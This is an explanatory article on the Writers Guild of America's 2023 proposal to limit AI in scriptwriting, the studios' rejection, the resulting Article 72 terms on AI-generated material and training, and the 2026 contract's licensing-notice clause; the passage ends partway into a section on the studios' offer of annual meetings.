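# The Writers Guild of America's March 2023 AI Proposal and the Studios' Rejection

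## The writers' contract and how AI entered the 2023 talks

In March 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of US film and television writers, asked the Hollywood studios to limit the use of artificial intelligence in scriptwriting. It was worried about generative AI, software that learns patterns from data, a process called training, and then produces content such as text. By May 1, when the talks failed, the Guild was demanding that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that its output not be used as source material for scripts, and that nobody use writers' work to train it. The studios rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings about technology instead. The writers went on strike the next day over many issues, including AI.

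The Guild is two allied unions, WGA West and WGA East. They originated in a 1954 merger between the Screen Writers Guild and a group of television and radio writers' unions, according to the Writers Guild of America East's *History of WGA Contract Negotiations and Gains*. They bargain together with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents all the major studios and hundreds of production companies. Every three years, according to the Writers Guild of America's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the two sides renegotiate the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), the contract that sets writers' minimum pay, credits and rights. A writer with enough clout can get better terms than the MBA's, except on credits, but only the Guild can waive a minimum.

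### A contract that reopens every three years

The MBA in force in March 2023, the Writers Guild of America's *Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2020), ran from May 2, 2020 through May 1, 2023. It let either side give notice that it wanted a new contract, but only between 90 and 60 days before the old one expired, which in 2023 meant between January 31 and March 2. Talks then had to start within 30 days of the notice.

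Under Article 7 the Guild gave up strikes, slowdowns and stoppages for as long as the contract ran. The two sides could presumably still have agreed on a mid-contract change, but the Guild would have had to ask for it without its main means of pressure. In practice, a term that the writers fail to win in one round of talks waits for the next. After 2023 the next round was due in 2026, because the contract that ended the strike took effect on September 25, 2023 and ran to May 1, 2026 (Los Angeles Times, 2023). *Will a chatbot write the next ‘Succession’?* (Scheiber and Koblin, 2023) reports that Mike Schur, who created *The Good Place* and sat on the Guild's negotiating committee, thought it possible that the studios would decide before 2026 that they could do without writers altogether.

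### What the contract counts as writing

The AI proposal makes little sense without five terms from this contract, because the Guild chose to work through them.

The MBA calls what a covered writer writes *literary material*. Article 1 lists the forms it can take, including stories, treatments, screenplays, teleplays, dialogue, outlines and plots, but does not specify an author. Under a separate clause, the term "writer" does not include any "corporate or impersonal purveyor" of literary material, a phrase the AMPTP cited in May 2023.

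*Assigned material* is whatever a company gives a writer to work from. *Source material* is a narrower category that can receive its own on-screen credit, such as "From a Novel by." The Writers Guild of America East's *Screen Credits Manual* applies the term to assigned work that was previously published or produced, such as a novel, a play or a series of articles, and to anything from outside the Guild's jurisdiction, such as a script by a non-professional. Research material is not source material, and neither is an earlier Guild writer's draft, even when the company assigns it.

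*Residuals* are payments to credited writers when a company reuses a film or programme. The Guild won the first residuals for cinema films in a 1960 strike. When a studio licensed a film to television, the residual was 1.2 percent of the fee, or $12,000 on a $1 million licence.

The company owns the copyright in a script it commissions, but the Guild has bargained back some of the rights for writers of original stories. These are called *separated rights*. The Writers Guild of America West's *Understanding Separated Rights* (2000) lists those that apply to cinema films. The writer may publish the script, or a book drawn from it, after a holding period. The writer may stage it as a play if the company doesn't do so within two years of the film's release. The company must pay the writer for sequels, and must offer the writer of an original screenplay the first rewrite. If nobody has made the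 film after five years, the writer has two years to buy the script back.

Suppose a studio hires two writers in early 2023, both at the minimum rate, for films with budgets of $5 million or more. It gives the first writer a published novel to adapt and owes at least $132,149 for a treatment and a screenplay. The novel is both assigned material and source material, so the novelist can expect a credit, and the screenwriter normally gets no separated rights. The exception is an adapter who departs so far from the book that the story is substantially new and who wins a "Screen Story" credit for it. The second writer receives no material and invents a story. The minimum for this writer is $20,312 higher, or $152,461, because the MBA adds a payment when the company furnishes no novel, play, treatment or story. If this writer receives the "Written by" credit, they also get the separated rights.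 Both writers collect residuals as long as they hold a writing credit.

A writer's pay therefore depends partly on how the contract classifies the material a studio provides at the start. The $20,312 is about 15 percent of the adapter's fee, and for a successful film the sequel payments could matter far more. If a studio could generate a story with software and have the contract treat it like a novel, the writer who turned it into a film might be classified as an adapter.

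### How the proposal arose

John August gives the fullest account of how the Guild came to take up AI. August wrote *Big Fish* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, co-hosts the screenwriting podcast *Scriptnotes*, and by 2023 had served on the negotiating committee four times, according to the Writers Guild of America's *Meet the Negotiating Committee*. He also runs a small company that makes screenwriting software. His account appeared on May 19, 2023, in the third week of the strike, when he was giving interviews about this proposal on the Guild's behalf, so it should be read as a participant's account.

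August (2023) writes in *My history with AI* that in August 2021 a friend introduced him to Amit Gupta, who was starting a company called Sudowrite and described its product as Photoshop for text. The demonstration, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, was a web page with a text box and buttons to rewrite or expand whatever the user had typed. August found it primitive and a bit magical. He worried almost at once about what it could do in the wrong hands, because if Sudowrite could build it, so could companies that had no qualms about replacing writers.

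August's company then made a small investment in Sudowrite, which listed him as an adviser. He writes that the title overstates his role, that he hardly used the product after the first few weeks, and that neither he nor his company ever made money from the stake. Most of this rests on his word alone. The connection gave him an early look at AI writing software, but the investment seems unlikely to have influenced the proposal much in either direction. Sudowrite was aimed at prose fiction, so a rule about screenplays would have done it little harm, and the Guild's demands helped it in no obvious way.

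Worry about AI became union business in June 2022. Stephen Follows, a data scientist who had worked with August before, was trying to write a screenplay with a friend using an early version of OpenAI's GPT tool, and he invited August onto their podcast to discuss it. The pair shared their screen and generated scenes that August judged to be below the standard of a first-year film student. He was more alarmed to hear that they were working with a Guild-signatory producer, meaning one whose company had signed the MBA. An amateur experiment would not have concerned the Guild, but a signatory's film would need a writer of record and a credit. August couldn't tell who the writer would be, who would get the credit, or whether anyone could hold copyright in the script.

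He took this to the Guild, and in early July 2022 had his first calls with its staff about how the existing rules would handle such a case. WGA West then set up a board committee to study the question, and the committee eventually recommended the proposal.

Besides August, at least one other Guild member was pushing the issue. This member, quoted by Disconnect, remembered emailing friends on the board to ask whether anyone was working on AI, and being drafted onto an existing committee. The member didn't know exactly how the committee had started, but named August, Deric Hughes and Dan Robichaud among the people on it, and described its discussions as a little theoretical until ChatGPT came out. The two accounts are consistent, but leave unclear who first had the idea.

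### Was it too early?

In November 2022, when the AI proposal came up as an addition to the Guild's bargaining aims, some members of the negotiating committee wondered whether it was the right time. ChatGPT had only just appeared, and very few people had tried it. Their doubt was reasonable, because a union can apply only so much pressure in one round of bargaining and writers had urgent complaints about pay. It is also risky to draft rules for a technology before anyone knows how employers will use it.

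August's answer was that the contract happened to expire before these systems were in wide use. By the time a much more capable version of ChatGPT had arrived, August writes, the guild could not wait another three years. The member quoted by Disconnect had made the same argument to the board.

The Guild's leaders also liked to cite the 2007–08 strike as a precedent. Writers had won MBA coverage of work made for the internet when there was still little of it. By 2021, streaming series accounted for nearly half of television employment, and the Writers Guild of America's *Contract Bulletins* concluded that the Guild had been right to act early.

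Home video is a less comfortable precedent. In 1973 the Guild won 1.2 percent of distributors' gross receipts on videocassette sales, well before most people owned a machine to play them. When cassettes became big business, the Guild and the studios disagreed about how to apply the formula. The Guild struck over it in 1985, the directors' union accepted the studios' version, opposition grew among the writers, and the strike collapsed after two weeks. The Guild then accepted a formula that paid 0.3 percent of distributors' gross. Bargaining early helped the Guild with streaming, but on cassettes it led to a clause whose meaning the two sides later disputed. That seems a fair warning for anyone writing a rule about AI in 2022, though more about the rule's wording than its timing.

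### The pattern of demands and the first session

The Guild's constitution requires members to vote before each round of talks on a *pattern of demands*, a list of bargaining aims. *WGA Sets Its Pattern Of Demands For Looming Contract Talks* (White, 2023) published the new list on February 27. The list had gone out with the unanimous backing of the negotiating committee and both unions' governing bodies, and members had until March 7 to approve it.

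AI was the twelfth of fourteen items on the list, which began with eight on compensation and residuals, followed by one on the pension and health funds and five on professional standards. The AI item read: "Regulate use of material produced using artificial intelligence or similar technologies." It came between an item on television writers' option contracts and one on discrimination and harassment. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Presents Pattern of Demands for Studio Contract to Members* pointed out that many of the other aims repeated those of 2020, when the pandemic had cut short the argument over pay. The AI item was new, and White thought it would be something of a surprise to the industry.

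The Guild grouped its list by subject and did not rank the items, so AI's position on the list is weak evidence of its priority. August gave better evidence when he told Scheiber and Koblin that AI had been secondary to compensation.

The item proposes to "regulate" material that AI has produced, rather than ban it, and does not address what goes into an AI model. It was deliberately vague. The Guild's leaders told members in their covering letter that the pattern gave general objectives and did not detail the proposals they would make. The negotiating committee worked those out separately before the talks.

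The talks opened on Monday, March 20, six weeks before the contract expired. AI came up in that first session, according to Screen Global Production's *Writers Guild of America proposal to allow AI in script writing* (2023), and two days later the Guild clarified its proposal on Twitter.

### The documents that record the proposal

The full text of the clauses the Guild proposed to the studios in March 2023 does not appear to be public, so any account of them has to rely on three kinds of document, all from the Guild's side.

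The earliest source is a thread of seven posts that the Writers Guild of America published on March 22, setting out the limits on AI text as a script or as source material. The Guild's two-page chart, *WGA Negotiations* (2023), lists its proposals and the AMPTP's offers in separate columns as of May 1, with a single row on AI. Negotiators also gave their own accounts, chiefly in August's post and in the interviews that he and Schur gave to Scheiber and Koblin. The AMPTP declined to comment for Scheiber and Koblin's article.

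These sources disagree on two points. August writes that the studios refused to make a counter-offer on AI, while the chart lists one, the annual meetings. The chart is more reliable here, since the Guild had no reason to credit the studios with an offer they hadn't made. August may have thought the meetings too insubstantial to count, as he complains in the same post about the prospect of three years of stalling with committees. The sources also differ on the number of demands. August described two key ones to Scheiber and Koblin, and the March 22 thread contains no ban on training, but the chart lists three demands, with training as the third. The documents don't show whether the Guild asked for the training ban from the first session and left it out of the thread, or added it during April.

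## The demand that AI text not count as a script or as source material

Both limits that the Guild announced on March 22 relied on the contract's definitions. The Guild wanted the studios to agree that AI-generated text was neither literary material nor source material, so that a writer who was given such text would be in the same position as one who was given nothing. It did not ask for a new fee or a new kind of credit.

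If AI text had been excluded only as source material, a studio could not have treated the writer as an adapter. But if an AI screenplay still counted as literary material, the studio could have said that the writer who revised it was only doing a rewrite. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) describes the fear behind the demand, that studios would generate drafts with AI and hire writers only to revise them.

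### The March 22 thread

The WGA began its thread by saying the proposal was meant to stop companies from using AI to undermine writers' pay, residuals, separated rights and credits. It then said the proposal would bar AI from serving as source material, creating writing covered by the MBA or rewriting it. AI text could not affect writing credits, and companies could not assign it to writers to adapt.

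In the fourth post, the Guild said a studio could make a writer aware of AI content, just as it might point the writer to a Wikipedia article. The Guild added that such research has no role in covered work or in the chain of title, the series of documents that shows who owns a script.

This comparison relies on the credit rule that research is not source material. Under a WGA chart, a screenplay also counts as original if the assigned material is non-fiction with no narrative. For example, a screenplay about an invented murder in a lighthouse is original even if the writer used an encyclopedia article about lighthouses.

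The comparison with Wikipedia works well for a page of background facts from a chatbot, but badly for a complete AI screenplay, which has a plot, characters and dialogue that the writer might keep. If a human amateur had written the same script, the Guild's own credit rules would have made it source material. So the Guild was asking for an exception, under which an AI script would count as research however much of it ended up in the film. That was reasonable to bargain for, but it didn't follow from the comparison with Wikipedia.

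The Guild's last three posts were about copyright and plagiarism. The Guild called AI output a regurgitation of what the software has been fed and said the software can't tell copyrighted text from text in the public domain. It also said that the output can't be copyrighted and that a program can't sign a certificate of authorship, the document in which a writer vouches for a script's origin. It called plagiarism "a feature of the AI process."

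The studios agreed about copyright, as they confirmed six weeks later. The plagiarism claim was much weaker. AI models can reproduce passages from their training data, but the Guild gave no evidence that they always do, and a new scene in a familiar style isn't plagiarism in the usual sense. The demand didn't depend on this claim, because a wholly original AI screenplay would threaten a writer's fee just as much as a plagiarised one.

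### A ban or a permission?

On March 21, the day before the thread, Variety had reported that the Guild would allow AI in scriptwriting as long as writers kept their credits and residuals. Slashdot's *The Writers Guild of America Would Allow AI In Scriptwriting* reproduces much of the article, which cited three sources. Variety said a writer could use ChatGPT without sharing credit. It also said that if an executive gave a writer an AI script to rewrite, the writer would still be the first writer on the project. Variety compared AI under this approach to tools such as a pencil or the screenwriting software Final Draft.

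Some people distrusted the story. No Film School, a website for filmmakers, suspected it was a "noisy headline" meant to divide writers before a possible strike. Futurism quoted a warning that the trade papers depend on the companies for advertising and access. Other outlets disagreed about what the proposal covered. Gizmodo's *Writers Guild of America Considers Letting AI Write Hollywood Scripts* reported that the Guild opposed scripts written entirely by AI, while Variety had reported that the proposal didn't address them.

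Whatever their motives, Variety's sources seem to have correctly described how the proposal would work. John August explained it in nearly the same terms two months later, saying that AI material would be neither literary material nor source material.

The confusion comes from the word "can't." "AI can't write literary material" could mean that companies are banned from having AI write scripts, or that they may do so but the result won't count as a script under the contract. The second reading removes one of the companies' main reasons to use the software, but a journalist could fairly report it as permission. The Guild used both kinds of language in its thread, writing that AI text could not affect credits and that companies could not assign it.

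The difference between a ban and a definition matters most if a company films an AI script without hiring a writer. Only a ban would stop the company, because there would be no writer whose fee or credit a definition could protect.

On balance, the documents suggest that the proposal would have restricted companies without banning the technology. The thread doesn't limit writers' own use of AI, so Variety was probably right about that. But its headline made a defensive proposal sound like a concession, and its example of an executive assigning a writer to rewrite an AI script conflicts with the thread. Without the text of the clause, it is impossible to say whether the Guild had formally proposed to forbid such assignments or had proposed only a definition and overstated its effect on Twitter.

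### What the rule was worth

Suppose that in early 2023 a studio generates a complete screenplay for a film with a budget of at least $5 million, then hires one writer at the minimum rate to rework it. The WGA's 2020 agreement defines a rewrite as significant changes to the plot, story line or relationships between characters in a screenplay. If the AI script counts as a screenplay, the writer is doing a rewrite, and the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2021) sets the minimum for that at $40,622. If the studio wants changes only to dialogue, narration or action, it can call the job a polish and pay $20,312.

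Under the Guild's rule, there is no earlier screenplay for contract purposes, so the studio owes $91,382 for a screenplay and another $20,312 because it has assigned no material. The total of $111,694 is 2.75 times the rewrite fee.

| | AI script counts | AI script doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum fee, budget of $5 million or more | $40,622 | $111,694 |
| Minimum fee, smaller budget | $26,646 | $54,561 |
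| Likely credit | "Screenplay by" | "Written by" |
| Share of residuals | 75% if someone else has a story credit, otherwise generally 100% | 100% |
| Separated rights | Normally none | Eligible |

Variety reported that a "screenplay by" credit earns 75 percent of the residuals and a "written by" credit earns all of them. According to the WGA (2022) guide to residuals, the screenplay writer gets 75 percent only if there is also a story credit, which earns the other 25 percent. If nobody has a story credit, the screenplay writer generally gets all the residuals. Credits for source material earn none.

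If this film later brings in $10 million from television and streaming, the 1.2 percent residual comes to $120,000. The writer would lose $30,000 of that if another person received the story credit, but the AI script alone would not reduce the residual. The threat to residuals was therefore smaller than Variety's figures suggested, and most of the money at stake was in the initial fee and the separated rights.

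Studios could still have saved some money under the rule. The minimum for an original screenplay with a treatment was $152,461, and a studio that used AI instead of commissioning a treatment would have paid $40,767 less. The rule also mattered less to writers who could already negotiate far more than the minimum.

### The studios' objection

The AMPTP responded publicly on May 4, two days into the strike, in a four-page document that it also posted as *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023). The AMPTP wrote that writers wanted to use AI in their creative process without changing how credits are determined, and that this was complicated because AI material can't be copyrighted. It concluded that the matter needed much more discussion.

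Copyright is a poor reason to delay a decision on credits. The studio normally owns the copyright in a commissioned script whoever gets the credit, and the Guild decides credits under the contract. The 2020 MBA also already covered text that nobody owns, defining "public domain" as literary material without copyright protection in the United States. A lack of copyright therefore didn't by itself stop a text from being literary material, so the Guild needed an explicit rule to exclude AI text.

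The objection is stronger as a point about ownership. A studio that pays for a script wants to own all of it, and may not if the writer pasted in text from a chatbot. The Guild made much the same point when it excluded AI text from the chain of title. If the Guild also wanted full credit for writers who used AI, as both Variety and the AMPTP reported, its position was a little awkward. But a studio can address the ownership problem by requiring writers to ask permission to use AI, without changing the rules for credits.

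The AMPTP also cited the MBA's clause on impersonal purveyors, arguing that the contract already limited "writer" to persons and that AI material therefore would not be eligible for writing credit.

This is correct, but it doesn't address the Guild's main worry, which was what would happen to a human writer who worked from AI-generated text. A novelist need not be a "writer" under the MBA either, yet a studio that assigns a screenwriter a novel to adapt still pays less than it would for an original script.

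TheWrap's *Hollywood Studios Weigh In* went further than the AMPTP and reported that the old contract forbade scripts written directly by AI, but the 2020 text contains no such ban. The closest provision is in its television section, where companies promise not to use certain exceptions, such as letting non-writers cut a script for time, to avoid employing writers.

According to August, the studios said in negotiations that the technology was new and that they were not inclined to limit their future use of it. This simpler reason seems to explain the rejection better than copyright does.

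### What the 2023 contract says

404 Media reported in *Disney and Netflix Concede AI Is Not a Person or a Writer* that the studios had conceded by August 2023 that AI was not a writer. The WGA (2023) published the September 25 memorandum of agreement, which contains the final terms and added Article 72 to the MBA.

Paragraph A defines generative AI, with ChatGPT and Llama among its examples, and excludes "traditional AI," such as the software behind visual effects. Under paragraph B, neither generative nor traditional AI is a writer, because neither is a person, so nothing that either writes is literary material. This applies to "this or any prior MBA," so it covers older contracts too.

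Paragraph C applies when a company gives a writer AI text and instructs the writer to base a script on it. The company must disclose where the text came from. The text doesn't count as assigned material when the company works out the fee, or as source material when the Guild determines credit, and it can't disqualify the writer from separated rights.

Paragraph C also provides that when a writer uses AI with the company's consent, the result is literary material. The same page of dialogue therefore counts as the writer's work if the writer generated it with permission, but does not count if an executive generated it. Variety had described a similar arrangement in March.

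Paragraph D protects the studios by requiring a writer to obtain consent before using generative AI and to follow the company's policies on it. The company may also reject any use that could endanger copyright. Under paragraph E, which protects writers, a company can't require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write literary material as a condition of employment. It can require programs that don't generate text, such as a plagiarism detector.

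These terms still let companies generate scripts with AI and tell writers to rewrite them, which the thread had ruled out. Paragraphs A to E also do not require a company to hire a writer, though copyright may give it a reason to. Susan Abramovitch, of the law firm Gowling WLG, suggested that the studios may have found a way to use AI in scriptwriting and still keep copyright in the work by having humans revise AI text.

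Paragraph C also has a gap, because it covers only AI text that nobody has "previously published or exploited." A studio could generate a short novel, sell it online and then hire a writer to adapt it. The companies promised not to publish AI text to evade the rule, but the Guild would have to prove that purpose, and a studio could answer that it had published the novel to make money from sales. If the studio instead bought an AI novel that someone else had already published, neither the promise nor the duty to disclose would seem to apply.

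### Did it protect anyone?

Barry Diller, the chairman of the media company IAC, thought the Guild had won nothing. He told CNBC that after months of work the negotiators had "a paragraph that protected nothing from no one" (Coyle, 2023, *Hollywood screenwriters' deal hints at future labor battles*).

The negotiators included a good reply in paragraph C of the contract, in the form of two worked examples. In one, a company that gives Writer A an AI screenplay to rewrite must pay the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the extra sum for work without assigned material. The company can pay the rewrite minimum only to Writer B, whom it hires later to revise Writer A's version. This is the case in the table above. At the new contract's first-year rates, which were 5 percent higher, the rule is worth about $74,600 to Writer A.

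In the other example, which concerns television, a company that supplies an AI-generated story and asks for a teleplay must pay for both story and teleplay. For an hour of network prime-time drama at early 2023 rates, the minimum was $41,773 for both, instead of $27,484 for the teleplay alone.

So Diller was wrong about pay, but the criticism has more force if the worry is about jobs. The Authors Guild, which represents book authors, welcomed the ban on compulsory AI use because of fears that studios would use AI to cut television writing staffs or replace them. Paragraph E protects hired writers from having to use the software, but it doesn't stop a company from deciding it needs fewer writers. JT Allen, a Writers Guild captain, told LAist that the terms were "extraordinarily good" but that more needed to be done, some of it beyond the power of the Guild and the studios.

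### The terms in practice

The 2026 MBA kept all of these protections, according to the WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an advice page that WGA West updated on November 13, 2026. The Guild tells members there that a company can't give them an AI-generated screenplay and pay a rewrite fee. It asks them to report any AI material they receive or any request to use AI, and it has appointed an advisory committee to follow writers' experiences.

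The Guild now reads parts of the contract broadly. Its member guide, *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, extends the duty of disclosure to AI-generated notes, but Paragraph C mentions only written material that the company tells the writer to use as the basis for a script. A studio could argue, with some support from the text, that notes on an existing draft are not such material.

Software that transcribes pitch meetings is a newer problem. The WGA advises writers to refuse it because a transcript gives the company the equivalent of free written material. Article 72 was a response to software that generates stories, and paragraphs A to E have no rule about software that transcribes a writer's spoken pitch.

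Neither the advice page nor the guide describes a case in which a company paid, or refused to pay, the full screenplay minimum for work on an AI draft. Perhaps studios rarely assign such drafts, since the rule leaves them little to gain. Studios could also be assigning them without disclosing it, and the writer may have no way to tell.

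## The demand that writers' work not be used to train AI

The Guild's third demand was absent from the March 22 thread. It first appeared publicly in the Writers Guild of America chart of May 1, where it reads, "MBA-covered material can't be used to train AI."

August wrote on May 19 as if the other two demands already dealt with training. He said that getting the definitions of literary and source material into the contract would ensure that nobody fed writers' work into the algorithm. But a studio could fully comply with a rule about AI text and still train a model on every script it owned. Later in the same post, August listed consent, credit and compensation for training data among the concerns that go well beyond the contract. The Guild may have given this demand less thought than the others.

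The ban would have been a term of the MBA, so it could have bound only the companies that signed it. A studio could not have trained its own model on its scripts or licensed them to a developer. But the ban would not have stopped developers from copying film dialogue from the internet, because OpenAI and most of its competitors had no contract with the Guild.

### The Nora Ephron problem

August and his colleagues feared what they called the "Nora Ephron Problem," after the writer of *When Harry Met Sally*, who died in 2012. Someone could feed her screenplays into a system and generate a "new" script in her voice. An Associated Press article in Fortune (2023) added the example of a gangster film in the manner of Mario Puzo, who wrote *The Godfather*. It also quoted the television writer Danny Strong, who was not yet terrified because he considered ChatGPT a terrible writer, but thought that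 could change.

The first two demands protected writers whom a studio hires to work on AI text. In the Ephron case, the studio may hire nobody, and the writer's own past work makes that possible. In *Scriptnotes, Episode 669*, August (2025) imagined competing with a version of himself that worked around the clock and could produce a million scripts, which he called unfair competition. His co-host Craig Mazin, who co-created the television series *The Last of Us*, replied that the human had already lost, so it wasn't competition.

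This conflates two harms, the imitation of one writer and the replacement of writers in general. August separated them by imagining a writer who discovers that none of their work was in a model's training data, and asked whether that would change how the writer felt. Mazin said no. August agreed, and concluded that training on a writer's own scripts wasn't necessarily the thing to focus on.

If that is right, the 2023 demand would have protected writers more from imitation than from replacement. A model that wasn't trained on Ephron's scripts will have trouble copying her voice, but it can learn to write a passable romantic comedy from novels, foreign films and amateur screenplays. Imitation is also the harm that copyright handles worst. Copyright protects the words and characters in a script but not a writer's general style, so a new script that merely sounded like Ephron might infringe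 nothing. It therefore made sense for the Guild to try to stop the training.

### Who can object

In September 2023, Coyle reported, 17 authors including John Grisham and George R.R. Martin sued OpenAI for using their copyrighted books. Screenwriters can rarely bring such a suit because the studio that commissions a script normally owns the copyright, whereas novelists normally keep theirs. On the podcast, Mazin told writers who complain of theft that they no longer own the stolen goods "because you took the money."

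The studio can therefore train on the script, or license it to someone else, without asking the writer. It can also choose not to sue a developer that uses the script without permission, and the writer usually can't sue in its place. Most writers could gain a say in these decisions only through the contract.

The MBA leaves the writer of an original work with certain rights, called separated rights, which differ between film and television. The MBA lists these rights for films, and training AI isn't among them. For television, the Guild reads Article 16.B as leaving the writer with every right that the company doesn't expressly take. On that reading, the creator of an original series may own the right to train AI on its script. Ephron, as a film writer, would have had a much weaker case.

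### Why the studios might want to keep the option

The studios said little about training in particular. They rejected all three demands, saying that the technology was new and that it was too early to bargain over it.

Two other sources have suggested motives for the studios, though neither had evidence of a plan. The law firm Fasken's *The WGA Strike* (2023) suggested that studios might come to see training AI as a productive use of their scripts. Mazin suspected that Apple and Amazon, which own both studios and AI businesses, might welcome the chance to replace writers.

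Another possible explanation is that the studios did not want to give up the right to sell their libraries for AI training before they knew what it was worth. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild demands studios stop tech companies from training AI* (2024), one reason most major studios had announced no AI deals by December 2024 was that nobody knew how to value their libraries for this purpose. Lionsgate, the studio behind *The Hunger Games*, had announced a deal in September 2024 for the AI company Runway to build it a new model to help with work such as storyboarding.

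### What the writers got in 2023

The 2023 contract does not ban training AI on writers' work. In Article 72, paragraph F of the WGA memorandum, the two sides acknowledge that the law on generative AI is "uncertain and rapidly developing," and each reserves all rights that the article does not expressly address. As Coyle summarized it, the Guild had left the matter to the legal system.

Under Paragraph F, for example, nothing in Article 72 stops a writer who has kept rights under Article 16.B, or the Guild on that writer's behalf, from asserting that those rights cover training AI on the writer's material and that the law doesn't otherwise permit it. The studios did not agree that the assertion would be correct.

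This gain is small but probably real. Labour arbitrators often treat a demand that a union made and then dropped as evidence that the contract doesn't grant it. The Guild had published its demand for a training ban, so a studio could have used the demand's failure against it in a later dispute. Paragraph F makes that harder. But its example covers only television, so it leaves out the screenplays in the Nora Ephron problem. A film writer would have to rely on the general reservation and find a right to assert.

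### The subtitles

In November 2024 *The Atlantic* published Alex Reisner's investigation into a data set called OpenSubtitles. In the passage August read on his podcast, Reisner reported that AI companies had trained on dialogue from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes. Nieman Lab's *Thousands of documentaries are fueling AI models* (2025) lists Apple, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce, Bloomberg and Anthropic among the data set's users.

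The dialogue came from a website where people can download subtitles taken from discs and streaming services. In 2020 the dialogue became part of The Pile, a large and popular collection of training data. The 2023 demand came too late to prevent this, and most of the companies involved hadn't signed the MBA anyway.

Subtitles also don't fit the Ephron problem well, because they contain no scene descriptions. August thought developers valued them as clean examples of conversation, useful for making a voice assistant sound natural as well as for writing scripts. Nieman Lab notes that the US Copyright Office and the courts have regularly treated subtitles as derivative works, which a film's existing copyright registration would probably cover. If so, any claim generally belonged to the studio.

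On December 11, 2024, the Guild wrote to the heads of seven studios, accusing tech companies of looting the studios' intellectual property and telling the studios to "come off the sidelines" and sue. TheWrap's *WGA Calls on Studios to Take ‘Immediate Legal Action’ on AI Companies* includes the full letter. Apple was not among the seven, although it makes television series and was on the list of companies that had used the subtitles.

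The legal argument went further than paragraph F. According to the letter, studios hold in trust, under Article 50 of the MBA, the rights reserved to certain writers, including the right to train AI on their work. The letter argued that the studios therefore have a fiduciary duty to prevent unauthorised training, meaning that they must act in the writers' interest.

Even if this is correct, it covers only writers with separated rights in television, while the Guild's letter called for action over any member's work. It also assumes that training is a reserved right, which paragraph F had left open. If the Guild ever won that point, the effects would go well beyond lawsuits against tech companies, because a studio that held the training right in trust for a writer could hardly sell it to an AI developer as its own.

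The studios declined to comment on the letter or didn't respond, the Los Angeles Times reported.

### The Copyright Office and the courts

The Guild tried a different approach to imitation in May 2025, when WGA West met with Copyright Office officials. WGAW's *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting on May 14, 2025* (2025) records that the Guild acknowledged that film and television writers generally don't hold the copyright in their work. John Rogers, a board member and co-creator of *Leverage*, had found 116 episodes of the show and its sequel series in *The Atlantic*'s database.

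The Guild asked the Office to make clear that material generated from a prompt "in the style of" a particular artist can't receive copyright protection, even after a human has edited it. Studios would then have much less reason to order an imitation Ephron script, since anyone could copy it. The rule would be hard to enforce because the Office would have to find out what someone had typed into the software, so the Guild also wanted a confidential way for writers to report employers who hid their use of AI.

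Some studios sued over images in 2025. Disney and Universal accused the image generator Midjourney of copying their characters in a lawsuit filed in June, and Warner Bros. Discovery filed its own suit against Midjourney in September.

The Guild itself has mostly supported lawsuits brought by others. The WGA lists two cases in which WGA West joined briefs. In November 2025 it supported Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, which had built a legal research tool. In October 2026 it joined two briefs in *The New York Times*'s case against Microsoft and OpenAI. One, filed with the actors', directors' and musicians' unions, argued that developers had used members' scripts, programmes and music without consent.

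These cases depend largely on fair use, the rule that lets people use copyrighted work without permission in some circumstances. A district court rejected that defence in the Ross case in February 2025. A month earlier, Rachel Antell of the Archival Producers Alliance had told Nieman Lab that many lawyers expected the defence to succeed for generative AI. August also doubted that studios could win a case based on training alone, and thought they would need to show that a model's output copied their work.

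If the developers win in court, studios will have little power to stop them, and the developers will have less reason to buy licences. The Guild originally demanded a promise between the studios and the writers, which would have held whatever the courts decided about copyright.

### The 2026 agreement

The WGA (2026) memorandum of agreement, dated April 4, adds a second part to paragraph G of Article 72. It requires a company to tell the Guild in writing if it grants a licence to train AI on literary material covered by the MBA. If the Guild asks, the company must also meet with it to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any."

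The duty applies only if the company receives compensation for the licence and the other party is a "non-affiliated third party." The AI system must also be commercially available and open to the public, and the purpose of the training must be to create new outputs.

| Use of a script covered by the MBA | 2023 demand | 2026 MBA |
|---|---|---|
| Studio trains its own model | Banned | No duty to notify |
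| Studio licenses it to an affiliated AI company | Banned | No duty to notify |
| Studio licenses it for a model closed to the public | Banned | No duty to notify |
| Studio licenses it, for payment, to an outside company for a public commercial model | Banned | Written notice, and a meeting if the Guild asks |
| Outside developer trains on it without a licence | Not covered | Not covered |

Amazon's studio could presumably pass scripts to Amazon's own AI developers without telling the Guild. A studio also would not have to notify the Guild if an outside company built a model for that studio's private use, as Runway agreed to do for Lionsgate.

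The Guild describes the term a little more broadly than the contract does. Its summary extends the duty to "the produced projects based on those scripts," but the clause mentions only literary material. A studio that licensed finished films without the screenplays could argue that it owed no notice. The Guild's advice page also suggests that the notice must cover payment to writers, but under the agreement, payment is only a subject for the meeting. The summary does acknowledge that the full agreement prevails where the two differ.

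The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026) said that licensing writers' work for training would become "slightly more onerous." This is a fair description because the writers have no veto or guaranteed payment, and the clause does not require the company to give notice before it signs. But without the clause, the Guild would have to learn of such licences from the press. Once it knows of one, it can ask for money or assert the rights that paragraph F still reserves.

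The WGA (2026) announced on April 24 that members had ratified the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38 percent. The vote is poor evidence of what they thought about the AI term, because the talks had centred on the Guild's health fund, which was due to receive at least $321 million in additional contributions. August, who had warned of the Nora Ephron problem in 2023, co-chaired the negotiating committee. The contract runs for four years instead of the usual three, so the studios won't face another strike deadline over training until May 1, 2030.

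## The studios' offer of annual meetings and how AI became a public issue

The studios' offer of annual meetings seems to have come late in the talks. A timeline that AMPTP (2023) published during the strike lists a 31-page package of proposals on April 14 and revisions of 40 pages on April 26 and 41 pages on April 30, the day before the contract expired. It doesn't show when AI first appeared in them. In Hyperallergic's *Striking Screenwriters Say No to ChatGPT*, Greg Iwinski, a comedy writer on the Guild's negotiating committee, said that the studios repeatedly avoided the subject and addressed it only "at the very end," when the Guild pressed them.

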